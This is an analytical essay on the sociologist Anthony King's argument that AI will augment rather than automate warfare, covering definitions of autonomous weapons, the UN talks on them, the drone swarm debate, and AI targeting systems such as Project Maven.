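# Anthony King's skepticism about fully autonomous weapons

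## What the killer robots debate is about and where Anthony King stands

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners who want to outlaw such weapons call them "killer robots". They differ from the remote-controlled drones familiar from the war in Ukraine, because a person steers those drones and chooses their targets. Governments have argued about autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. Anthony King disagrees with the many scholars, engineers and former officials who have predicted over the same period that these weapons will take over much of the fighting.

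King is a sociologist of armed forces. He is professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, where he also directs the Strategy and Security Institute. Before turning to AI, he wrote *Command*, about generals, and *Urban Warfare in the Twenty-First Century*. His 2024 article "Robot Wars", in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, argued against the idea that autonomous drone swarms will dominate future battlefields. He followed it a year later with a book based largely on interviews.

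King (2025) argues in *AI, Automation, and War* that AI will replace neither commanders nor the people who fight under them. He says armies have used AI, and will keep using it, mainly to process data in quantities and at speeds that no human staff could manage. This lets commanders see more of the battlefield and plan, pick targets and run cyber operations faster. King calls this augmentation, meaning that AI helps people do a task, whereas automation would replace them.

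King still expects AI to reshape warfare as gunpowder and railways did, and he says it plays a crucial part in Ukraine's defence, where it sifts intelligence for human officers. His own worry is what he calls the military-tech complex, the alliance of armed forces, defence ministries and technology companies that supplies data, software and staff to military operations. A tank maker could leave once it had delivered its tanks, but military software needs constant revision, so the companies send engineers into headquarters to work beside the officers. King fears the influence this gives private firms over war. Jack Watling, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London who praised King's book, put him at the "conservative end" of opinion on how far AI will transform war.

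The people King disagrees with have different fears. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, worried late in life that machines would start to make strategic decisions, including when and how to fight. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the defence analyst Paul Scharre have written more about machines that fire weapons on their own, which is the subject of the killer robots debate.

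### Three wordings and one drone

People in this debate often mean different weapons by the same words. In July 2026, Tan complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, just as the Pentagon was putting AI into more of its weapons.

The American definition is the most exact. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which governs autonomy in US weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been dropped, but the change has little effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The directive classifies weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage only individual targets or "specific target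 groups" that an operator has selected.

In a 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defined autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After someone launches such a weapon, it strikes when its sensor readings match a general profile of a target. The user therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. *Code and Conflict*, a report on regulating these weapons from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, uses almost the same definition.

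Campaigners focus on human control. Human Rights Watch (2024), a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote of weapons that "operate without meaningful human control", with the machine determining where, when or against what to apply force. Many campaigners and states want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person understands each use of force and can decide on it or stop it.

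Suppose a soldier launches a drone towards an area twenty kilometres away, with orders to find and hit any tank there. The Pentagon would call this an autonomous weapon because the soldier has chosen a class of target, and its directive expressly rules out treating a class, or even a particular model of tank, as a specific target group. Suppose instead that scouts have found a column of six tanks, and the soldier sends the same drone, with the same software, against that column. The drone is now semi-autonomous, even if it does the final searching and decides when to strike, because a particular formation does count as a specific target group. Under the ICRC's wording it is probably still autonomous, since it picks one tank out of the six by comparing its camera images with a stored profile.

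Giving the soldier an abort button makes the drone harder to classify. The Department of Defense calls a weapon that an operator can watch and override an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", and still counts it as autonomous. A news report in the Cyprus Mail (2021) described fully autonomous weapons as having no human-operated "kill switch", which would exclude the supervised drone. Someone who cares about meaningful human control would first ask how large the search area is, how long the drone may hunt, and whether the soldier has good reason to think that no civilians are nearby. They might accept a drone confined to a stretch of empty steppe for ten minutes.

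Depending on the definition, armies have used autonomous weapons for decades or have hardly begun to. Warships have long carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Human Rights Watch accepts that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, and adds that their makers and users limited the kinds of target, how long the weapons operated and where. The new worry is about weapons without those limits.

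US policy does not require a person to approve every strike. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on the policy at the Pentagon, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and world leaders keep citing this nonexistent requirement. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive those reviews in cases of urgent military need, and supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles are exempt.

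### The campaign and its arguments

Human Rights Watch and several other non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in London the following April. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, mainly demands a treaty that would ban some of the autonomous weapons that meet the Pentagon's definition and regulate the rest. The ban would cover weapons that by their nature cannot be used with meaningful human control, as well as those that target people. The rules for other autonomous weapons would keep a person in control. Such a treaty could allow a ship's anti-missile gun but would ban a drone that hunts for men with rifles.

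Only some of the arguments for the treaty assume that the weapons will work well, and it matters for judging King's position which ones do.

One fear is that autonomous weapons would make mass killing cheap. In July 2015 a large group of AI researchers warned in an open letter that these weapons would be easy and fairly cheap to make, and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Russell has since said that a single shipping container could hold a million small armed drones. On this view, killing has always been limited by the number of people available to do it. A million rifles need a million soldiers, but one person could release a million autonomous drones, which could select their victims by age or sex. The low price also raises the fear that such weapons will spread to armed groups, since a militia that could never build a nuclear bomb might well buy drones.

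The debate also covers escalation. Human Rights Watch lists an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, two German arms-control researchers, argue that uncrewed systems have already made leaders more willing to use force where the risk to a crew would once have made them hesitate. Speed adds to the danger, because if both sides let machines return fire on their own, a border incident can grow before anyone with authority has heard of it.

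All of this assumes that the drones can reliably recognise what they are looking for, get past jamming and air defences, and run with few technicians. Otherwise, a container of them would have little military use.

The argument from dignity makes no such assumption. On this view, letting a machine decide whether to kill someone wrongs that person, whoever they are and however accurate the machine is. The argument from responsibility also applies to well-engineered weapons, though it is strongest when something goes wrong. If the soldier's drone hit a school bus, the soldier would not have chosen the bus, the programmer would have written the software years earlier without meaning any harm, and no court could punish the drone. Campaigners conclude that nobody would be held responsible for a killing that someone ought to answer for.

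Another argument against the weapons is that they will make mistakes. This argument, by contrast, grows stronger the worse they perform, and it is the most open to a technical reply. The roboticist Ronald Arkin holds that because machines feel neither fear nor hatred, they could kill fewer people unlawfully than soldiers do. If he is right, the argument from error is much weaker, but the argument from dignity is unaffected.

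King's skepticism therefore both weakens and supports the campaign's case. If he is right that autonomous weapons will not come to dominate war, the million-drone container looks much less urgent. But part of his argument is that AI copes badly with the confusion of real battlefields, which is a reason to expect errors from any autonomous weapons that armies do use.

### The talks in Geneva

UN member states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013. Most of the discussions have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block the rest. In December 2021, the Cyprus Mail reported, the parties could not agree to open negotiations and settled for more discussion. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also tried the UN General Assembly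 in New York, where Human Rights Watch (2025) counted officials from 96 countries at a meeting in May 2025, but no negotiations followed.

Pressure to restrict autonomous weapons grew in 2026. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global ban on weapons he described as "morally repugnant" (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*). In August, he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for a binding agreement. They said that even arms manufacturers wanted clearer law (JURIST, 2026, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*).

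On 5 September the Geneva experts finished three years of work on a text that could serve as the basis for a treaty. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that 128 countries backed it. Human Rights Watch (2026) considered it good enough to start negotiations. The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts. The final text lost references to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Its scope also narrowed from all of international law to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.

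The experts also dropped the reference to ethical considerations, which may be the most significant cut for the campaign's arguments. Humanitarian law requires, among other things, that attackers distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep harm to civilians proportionate. A good enough machine might one day meet those requirements. Under the argument from dignity, meeting them would not be enough, but the surviving text offers little support for that argument.

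On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The rules that states propose over the two years could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting treaty negotiations outright, but their proposal failed. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, also failed to get such negotiations launched by his 2026 deadline.

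Around 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that backed moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were voting parties to the convention, which was already a majority, but decisions required consensus. ABC News reported that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

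### Which question King answers

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to separate whether autonomous weapons will work, whether armies will come to rely on them, and whether anyone should be allowed to use them. These questions can have different answers. Anti-personnel landmines work, and armies relied on them for decades, but most of the world's states have banned them because a mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. A weapon might also be lawful and do well in trials but stay rare because it costs too much, breaks too often or does its job worse than a piloted drone.

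King mainly addresses whether armed forces will rely on autonomous weapons. He looks at what they have done with AI and concludes that they use it to inform people, and will mostly continue to do so. His conclusion depends partly on whether the weapons work, and on this he chiefly argues that success in a simulation or a staged trial is weak evidence of success in battle. His thesis doesn't settle whether states should permit autonomous weapons, since a reader could accept all of it and still want a treaty against them on grounds of dignity or responsibility.

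One confirmed autonomous attack would show that such a weapon can work on a given day, but King's claim is about what armies depend on. A widespread rollout would contradict that claim, while a few isolated cases would not. Activists told reporters at the November talks that drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely rolled out, according to ABC News. King calls the book provisional. He tries not to look more than about ten years ahead, and he allows that events may overtake his account.

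## King's case against drone swarms, from theory and past battles

### The writers King opposes

Stuart Russell, who fears that machines will be used for mass murder, helped make the short film *Slaughterbots*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released it in November 2017. In the film, tiny drones with face recognition and small explosive charges assassinate a senator and attack students on a university campus. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, says it had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, and quotes Russell on its point, that "you can launch as many as you want". Russell's example of a shipping container with a million drones comes from his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC.

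Kenneth Payne, a British military scholar who wrote *I, Warbot* (2021), is more interested in how such machines would fight. He argues that AI changes the nature of war by "introducing non-human decision-making", since software feels no fear or pity and can decide faster than people. One of his examples is AlphaDogfight, a 2020 simulated air combat contest in which a program called Falco beat a human fighter pilot 5–0. Falco often made head-on gun attacks, which human pilots tend to avoid because they risk a collision.

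Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer worry that drone swarms could start a war nobody intended. In a 2017 article, they imagined two hostile swarms close together during a crisis. Each side's software would have seconds to detect whether the other had begun an attack, so it could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's exhaust and open fire. Both governments would also have a reason not to wait, because whoever fires first might destroy much of the other swarm.

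Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. In *Army of None* (2018) he asked what happens "when a Predator drone has as much autonomy as a Google car". The Carnegie Council (2018) said in its introduction to a talk he gave that May that the technology had not reached that point but would very soon. His next book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), is about the wider contest between states over data, computing power, talent and institutions.

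King treats these writers as part of a growing consensus that AI will automate war. That's fair up to a point, but King's case is about swarms fighting armies, while Russell's worst case is an attack on people who cannot shoot back. Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, judges that armed autonomous swarms would be highly effective against such "soft targets" but much less dependable as a deterrent, because armies have defences. A swarm that is useless against an armoured brigade could still massacre a crowd.

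### What a swarm can do

King (2024), in *Robot Wars*, argues that scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do, underestimate how much they depend on other weapons, and wrongly presume that they will favour the attacker. He submitted the article in March 2023, before small drones had spread along the whole Ukrainian front in their later numbers. He later added three citations of an interview he conducted in May 2023 with a US Army sergeant at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California. The sergeant's account of working with drones is useful, but it is only one source.

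Much of the argument depends on what counts as a swarm. In the BBC's *How swarming drones will change warfare*, Scharre compared a swarm to a football team whose players work out among themselves where to run, without the coach telling each one. Kallenborn makes the same distinction, and uses the term "drones en masse" for drones that people coordinate, whether live or by programming their moves in advance.

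By that standard, one of King's own examples looks doubtful. At Fort Irwin in 2023, operators sent 97 drones at a target in several groups from different directions, while one person watched and could abort. King calls this swarm essentially autonomous but also says it was preprogrammed. The 103 unarmed micro-drones in a 2016 Pentagon test came closer because they made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation as they flew.

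King's main objection, that staged trials are weak evidence about battle, fits AlphaDogfight well. Falco had its opponent's exact position at every moment, and training rules had discouraged its human opponent from taking head-on shots. Falco also faced no clouds, mechanical faults or change of mission. The objection was sound, but a later test has weakened the example. In September 2023 the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled jet against a crewed F-16 in real flight, and the safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights. However, nobody fired live weapons, and a colleague flew the opposing jet.

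Two pairs of scholars give this objection a theoretical basis. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay treat AI as an easy way of making predictions, which works well when people have good data and clear goals. Online shops usually have both, but armies often have neither, and their enemies try to spoil the data. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen add that a commander must reason about things that no past dataset contains, whereas Go and chess are closed systems with fixed rules.

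Both pairs write mainly about command, so their arguments apply only partly to weapons. Deciding whether to attack a town requires judgment about politics, allies and civilians, whereas deciding whether a shape in a camera image is a tank is a prediction task, which Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do well if the data are good. Their reasoning is therefore a strong argument against an AI general but a weaker one against a drone that a person has sent to a stretch of front with no civilians in it.

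The comparison with self-driving cars has aged worst. King's evidence dates from 2014 to 2019. It includes a report that Google's cars relied on extremely detailed maps and struggled in bad weather, and news of a 2016 collision with a bus, the first crash one of the cars caused. King infers that if a rich company could not make a car cope with Californian streets, where other drivers mostly obey the rules, an army is unlikely to make a drone cope with a ruined city full of people trying to destroy it.

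By 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week in several American cities. General AI models have improved even faster. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2016 bus incident is too old to show that AI still cannot handle an open, messy environment.

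Still, driverless cars operate on city streets that are messy but not hostile. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In December 2025 a power cut there darkened the traffic lights and many Waymo cars stopped in the road, partly because so many requests for confirmation reached the company's remote staff at once. Nobody was attacking the system that day, whereas an enemy would use decoys and smoke and jam the link to the remote staff. The most capable AI models also run in data centres, so a drone that loses its radio link has only the software that fits on its own small processor.

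But the comparison with driverless cars also overstates how reliable drones need to be. A car that fails on one trip in a hundred is unacceptable, but a drone that misses half the time may still be worth buying if it costs a few hundred dollars and its misses do not hit civilians or the army's own troops. The sky also has fewer obstacles than a street. So some weapons can be used without meeting the standard of reliability that held back driverless cars for years, which is worrying.

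Jamming can also be used to argue both for and against swarms. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes a force of 500 drones that share a picture of the battle over short-range links while the enemy jams their connection to headquarters. In this account, autonomy solves the problem of jamming. Kallenborn points out that a real swarm depends on messages between its drones, so an enemy can attack those messages or look for weaknesses in the control software. Separately piloted drones do not have that vulnerability.

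King's caution still looks reasonable after more recent trials. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes a January 2026 test in Florida, in which the US military attacked simulated targets, including an inflatable tank. Officials called it the first swarm attack with live explosives on American soil. It was a real step, but against a target that could not move or jam the drones. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute judge that swarms have worked in live-fire trials but have not appeared at meaningful scale in Ukraine. For now, they say, armies can have one operator handle several drones.

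Even ordinary drones can be hard to deploy. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, described an exercise at Fort Irwin in which a unit planned to fly 42 drones but managed only four. The unit had problems with batteries and generators, and its control stations jammed one another unless soldiers placed them more than 35 feet apart. The soldiers had no solution for this in a cramped position. Yet those four drones helped 18 soldiers find nearly half of all the mortar targets in an eight-day battle. I would not base a theory on either result, but armies can presumably fix generators sooner than they can overcome an enemy's countermeasures.

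### Tanks, a wall and a Turkish drone

That exercise also illustrates King's argument that drones have always fought as part of a larger force, since the drones found the targets and the mortars hit them. One of his cases is the 2008 battle of Sadr City, for which he relies on a RAND Corporation study by David Johnson, M. Wade Markel and Brian Shannon.

Sadr City is a crowded district of Baghdad with around two million people. In late March 2008 the Mahdi Army, a Shia militia, began firing rockets from there at the Green Zone, the fortified centre of government. The American brigade in the area had attack helicopters, armed Predator drones and smaller surveillance drones. All the drones were remote-controlled. Operators could watch a crew launch a rocket, follow its vehicle to a hiding place and strike there, sometimes hitting more than the original crew. This was impressive, and new for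 a brigade at the time.

It did not settle the battle. The short-range rockets had to be fired from the southern end of the district, so the Americans decided to take that part and cut it off with a concrete wall about three miles long. From mid-April, soldiers put up the sections, each about twelve feet high, while tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles protected them. The wall threatened the militia's access to its launch sites and to a market that brought it money. When its fighters came out to stop the work, they exposed themselves to tanks, snipers, helicopters and drones. Over the month, the armoured vehicles fired more than 800 tank shells and about 12,000 cannon rounds. By mid-May the militia had lost perhaps 700 fighters and accepted a ceasefire.

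Johnson and his colleagues concluded that surveillance and strikes from above had mattered a great deal, and that ground forces had been essential. King's point follows, because without the wall the fighters could have stayed hidden among civilians and the drones would have had far fewer targets. But without the drones, more Americans would probably have died building the wall. The drones and the ground forces depended on each other, and most weapons depend on other forces in a similar way. Tanks need infantry, fuel and artillery, but they were still important in the twentieth century.

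King also uses a count of Russian equipment losses in Ukraine. The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish remote-controlled drone that carries small guided bombs, became famous in the first weeks of the Russian invasion. By the time King submitted his article in March 2023, Oryx, a website whose volunteers record losses from photographs and video, had listed more than 9,000 Russian items. Its separate list of what TB2s had destroyed had roughly a hundred, about one per cent of the total. Russian artillery had been firing around 20,000 shells a day in the summer of 2022, according to a RUSI report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds that King also cites.

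The one per cent figure is a useful corrective to Ukrainian songs praising the TB2, but it has problems as a measurement. Ukraine had only a few dozen TB2s, so a small share is unsurprising. TB2s film their own strikes, which makes their hits easier to confirm than a howitzer's, but the figure excludes the targets they found for howitzers. Above all, it covers only one type of large drone, which Russian air defences could shoot down once they were properly organised.

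In early 2025 Watling and Reynolds attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small, cheap drones. Within two years, then, the TB2 count had become a badly misleading guide to drones in general. But people steered most of the small drones, so their success weakens King's evidence much more than his thesis about autonomy.

Military officers disagree about what to do next. Admiral Tony Radakin, then the outgoing head of the British armed forces, said that drones alone would not win wars, according to Breaking Defense's *Beware ‘drone-tastic’ thinking*. In *Achtung—Swarm!*, Bolen (2025), a US Army major, thinks armies have so far used drones much as they used tanks and aircraft in the First World War, singly or in small groups. He proposes whole units built around massed drones. If he is right, the other arms could end up supporting drones, but drones would still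 need them.

### Whether swarms help the attacker

Payne and others expect swarms to favour the offence, because many cheap drones arriving together could overwhelm a defence. King answers with Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist of war, who held that defence is the stronger form of fighting. Clausewitz argued that it is easier to keep something than to take it. The defender also knows the ground, can prepare it, and benefits from any time that passes without a decisive result, while the attacker has to leave cover and move. Clausewitz thought a weaker side chooses defence because it offers more protection for the same strength, though he did not think that defenders always win or that anyone should defend for ever.

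On drones, King relies on a 2022 study by Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and two colleagues. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. An aircraft must come close enough to find its target, and each minute it spends looking gives radar operators a chance to find it. Defenders on the ground can switch off their radars, move, jam or set out decoys, while attackers can fly low or try to trick the defenders into revealing themselves. Drones face the same contest as other aircraft. They are often small, which helps them, but many are slow and depend on a radio link.

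Calcara and his co-authors tested this on Libya, Syria and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Believers in a drone revolution favour the last example, in which Azerbaijan's TB2 drones destroyed many Armenian vehicles on camera. But Armenia had mostly old air defences that coped badly with drones, and Azerbaijan flew converted biplanes over the front to bait Armenian crews into revealing their positions. On this reading, a skilled Azerbaijani force that used drones among other tools beat an unprepared Armenian one.

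The study is persuasive about drones like the TB2, but it's less clear how far its findings apply to other kinds. A thousand small drones do not need to hide from a defender with two hundred interceptors. In September 2026 David Petraeus, a retired US general and former director of the CIA, said there was at present "no defence" against swarms, according to Lucorg's *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*. The same report says that large swarms are some way from being practical, so nobody has yet had to build such a defence in earnest. Defenders would presumably use swarms too, and theirs could wait on the ground with full batteries. The front in Ukraine has moved little since 2023, so there is no sign there that cheap drones make it easier to take territory.

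However, not every attack aims to take territory. A government can destroy parked bombers or a power station without holding the ground afterwards. Some also question whether offence against defence is the right comparison. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* explains that Scharre and others have suggested autonomy will help poorer and weaker forces, because insurgents can buy large numbers of weapons cheaply and may care less about hitting the wrong person. Insurgents may both attack and defend, so helping them would not necessarily favour either offence or defence.

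King's claim is also compatible with most of Altmann and Sauer's argument. The crisis they describe depends on what each government expects to happen in the next few minutes. If both fear they will lose their swarms by waiting, both have a reason to fire early, even if Clausewitz is right about the campaign that follows.

### What old battles can prove

No army at Sadr City or in Nagorno-Karabakh fought with a large autonomous swarm. Such a swarm might differ from the TB2 drone in price and numbers by a factor of a thousand, so those battles cannot show what it would do or how much it could achieve. The battles can refute general claims, such as the claim that drones win wars by themselves. They can also reveal problems that a new weapon is unlikely to remove. Attackers will still have to approach, defenders will still adapt, and drones will still need recharging.

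In his book, King cites the philosopher David Hume, who argued that no number of past collisions between billiard balls logically guarantees what will happen at the next one. King uses this argument against people who predict robot wars from a few demonstrations, but it also applies to him. In June 2025, in an article available from Caithness Business as *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare*, he wrote that true autonomy "is still rare in combat - and will remain so". The claim that it will remain rare is a forecast. Past battles make it a reasonable one for the next few years, but I don't think they support it much beyond that.

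### Where Scharre and King part

Of King's opponents, Scharre agrees with him most. A month after the film *Slaughterbots* came out, Scharre dismissed it as "very much science fiction" in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where he works. Mind Matters (2018) reproduced his list of the film's doubtful assumptions, including that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill civilians and that nobody would have an effective defence. The second is close to King's complaint. When Russell's side replied, Scharre observed in a piece for CNAS (2018) that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because so much depends on politics and institutions. That point is consistent with King's approach as a sociologist.

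King and Scharre also agree about where AI matters most. Scharre wrote in 2019 that its deepest military uses were "likely to be in information processing and command and control", a passage that Scott quotes to argue against Russell in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*. King's main argument in his book is nearly the same.

King and Scharre disagree about swarms. Scharre predicted in 2014 that forces would fight as swarms with "greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed", according to The Nation (2024). In an interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in December 2025, he still thought a shift to swarming warfare was probably likely over the next several decades, but said the drones in Ukraine were mostly remote-controlled and not really cooperating. King expects that pattern to last, and says that even autonomous swarms would need programmers and operators behind the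 front.

Scharre and King disagree more deeply about speed. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that war might approach a "battlefield singularity", a point at which events move too fast for people to follow. Each side would hand more decisions to machines because it feared that the other already had. He has long compared the danger to the stock market's flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading, but no outside authority can do the same for two armies. King answers that commanders do far more than react. They define a mission and weigh what their political leaders want, and faster data processing does not remove that work. His argument is convincing for a headquarters planning an offensive, but much less so for a ship with thirty seconds to stop a missile.

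King is looking about ten years ahead and Scharre several decades, which explains some of their disagreement and means both could turn out to be right. They disagree more fundamentally about whether today's piloted drones are a stage on the way to autonomy.

Scharre doubts that a legal ban on all autonomous weapons would hold, since a state that kept its promise could lose to one that cheated. *Army of None* discusses narrower options, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could give those up more easily than weapons that attack missiles or tanks, where seconds count. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he asked where the United States, Russia and China might agree. If King is right about how little swarms offer, states should lose little by accepting such limits. The American and Russian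 governments' resistance to binding rules in Geneva suggests that they expect more from these weapons than King does, or at least want to keep the option.

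## What King's interviews and AI targeting systems show

"Robot Wars" drew mostly on theory and past battles. For the book that followed, King interviewed 126 people in armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies in the United States, Britain and Israel. He compared their accounts with published strategy documents and recent wars, chiefly those in Ukraine and Gaza.

### What armies want from AI

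In *Digital Targeting*, King (2024) reviewed American, British and NATO strategy papers and found that they all gave data priority over robots. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former Pentagon official Bob Work, thought intelligence work might suit AI better than any other part of national security. It expected many uses of AI in war to "complement, rather than supplant" people.

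That is a fair reading of the American and British papers, but NATO's gives it little support because it never mentions targeting. King infers from NATO's emphasis on using AI responsibly that it has targeting in mind. Governments also have an obvious reason to sound reassuring in public. A British paper did mention swarms, quoting Boris Johnson, then prime minister, imagining a soldier who could choose between an air strike, a cyberattack and a swarm of drones.

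The people King interviewed similarly described armies using AI for planning, targeting and cyber operations. For planning, programs such as Ukraine's Delta combine reports from many sources into a shared digital picture of the battlefield. King compares this to earlier advances in map-making, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. Staffs have also experimented with using language models to summarise intelligence and suggest what the enemy might be doing, though officers still have to interpret the results. AI has helped Russia and Ukraine disrupt each other's war efforts through cyber operations, but neither has destroyed the other's military power that way.

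King thinks targeting may matter most, and he expects faster targeting to make wars slower. If sensors can detect any group of soldiers that moves, and artillery can hit it within minutes, neither side can move much until it has destroyed the other's sensors. StrategyPage's *Book Review* gives his example, the battle of Bakhmut, where infantry and artillery fought at close quarters from July 2022 to May 2023 with drones overhead.

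Interviews are a good way to find out about current practice. An officer who has spent a year with a targeting program knows which parts people use and which they ignore, and strategy papers don't record this. But people who work on secret weapons cannot talk about them, so King might have heard much the same whether or not a large secret program existed. Company staff also have a commercial interest, since anyone who sells targeting software would like the public to believe that a person makes the decisions. The book hardly covers China or Russia. It is good evidence of what three closely allied countries were openly doing, but much weaker evidence of what armies in general will choose.

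In one of King's main cases, the British Army's 8 Engineer Brigade helped Liverpool in November 2020 to test people for COVID-19, including those without symptoms. At first the brigade put its test sites wherever the council had arranged access. Then its mapping specialists combined health records, population density and traces of the virus in waste water. They found that the sites had been serving the "worried well" in richer areas, so the brigade moved mobile sites into poor, crowded neighbourhoods. Its commander told King he had begun by looking for the virus as he would have looked for the Taliban.

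The brigade's case is a good example of soldiers and civilian scientists pooling data to find something hidden, but it is weak evidence about AI because King says the brigade did not routinely use machine learning.

### How Maven turns data into a target

Project Maven is a better example. The Pentagon started it in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and algorithms could search the footage for likely targets. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, also wanted to put everything on one digital map with AI built in. The journalist Katrina Manson said in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment that this was controversial within the team. Palantir, an American company that makes data analysis software, later built the Maven Smart System.

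Maven is now a decision-support system, which means that it analyses data and proposes plans or targets for people to approve or reject. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describe most of the steps. Suppose an enemy has hidden a mobile missile launcher beside a road:

1. A satellite photographs the road, a drone films it, and a receiver picks up a radio signal nearby. Maven brings these separate reports together.
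2. Image-recognition software picks out a shape and classifies it as a probable launcher. Other tools track it and connect it with the radio signal.
3. The launcher appears on a map that also shows friendly forces. A commander can ask for a list of all missile batteries, ranked by importance. Since late 2024, Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, has helped produce such lists.
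4. Maven works out which unit is best placed to attack and suggests a direction of approach and a weapon. AI tools also estimate the likely harm to people and buildings nearby.
5. An officer approves the strike, changes it or rejects it.
6. After the strike, the software goes through the damage reports and produces a new list, which may include the same launcher if it survived.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders used to need eight or nine systems for this work. BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems* reports that Maven also assesses whether a strike would be legal before an officer sees the options.

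In this example, the officer first gets involved at the fifth step, after the software has already determined a good deal. An officer can easily reject a flagged launcher that looks like a lorry. It is much harder to notice a launcher that the software missed, or a school that an old file lists as a barracks, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. To catch these errors, the officer would need time and another source of information.

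Simona Soare, a panellist at the book's launch, made a broader version of this point. According to the University of Exeter, she suggested that AI might soon filter information so thoroughly that it would shape, or even determine, how a commander thinks. King usually replies that commanders still make the important decisions. That doesn't fully answer her objection, because a commander could keep all their formal powers and still see only what the software had selected.

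### Programmers in the headquarters

Military people often call an arrangement like this a "human-machine team". King rejects the phrase because it makes a tool sound like a colleague and leaves out the people who prepare the data and keep rewriting the code. He prefers "military-tech teaming", by which he means officers, programmers and data engineers working together in one headquarters. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, a review by Ioannis Kalpouzos, endorses this attack on what it calls "AI fetishism". StrategyPage's reviewer misses the distinction and presents King as a supporter of human-machine teams.

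King's main example is Task Force Dragon, which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps ran from Wiesbaden in Germany to support Ukraine in 2022. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, hired a former Exxon executive, Jared Summers, as chief technology officer and set up a data cell of soldiers and civilians. The corps still could not write the algorithms it needed, so it relied on Palantir, which adapted software from the campaign against Islamic State.

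According to King, this work may have helped Ukraine strike a Russian headquarters near Izyum on 1 May 2022, killing a general and wounding Valery Gerasimov, Russia's most senior officer. His evidence for American involvement is weak. Much of the targeting process is secret, he draws heavily on a Washington Post column, and he says only that the corps "seems" to have played a role. He also thinks an American HIMARS rocket launcher probably fired the shots, but the first HIMARS did not reach Ukraine until June.

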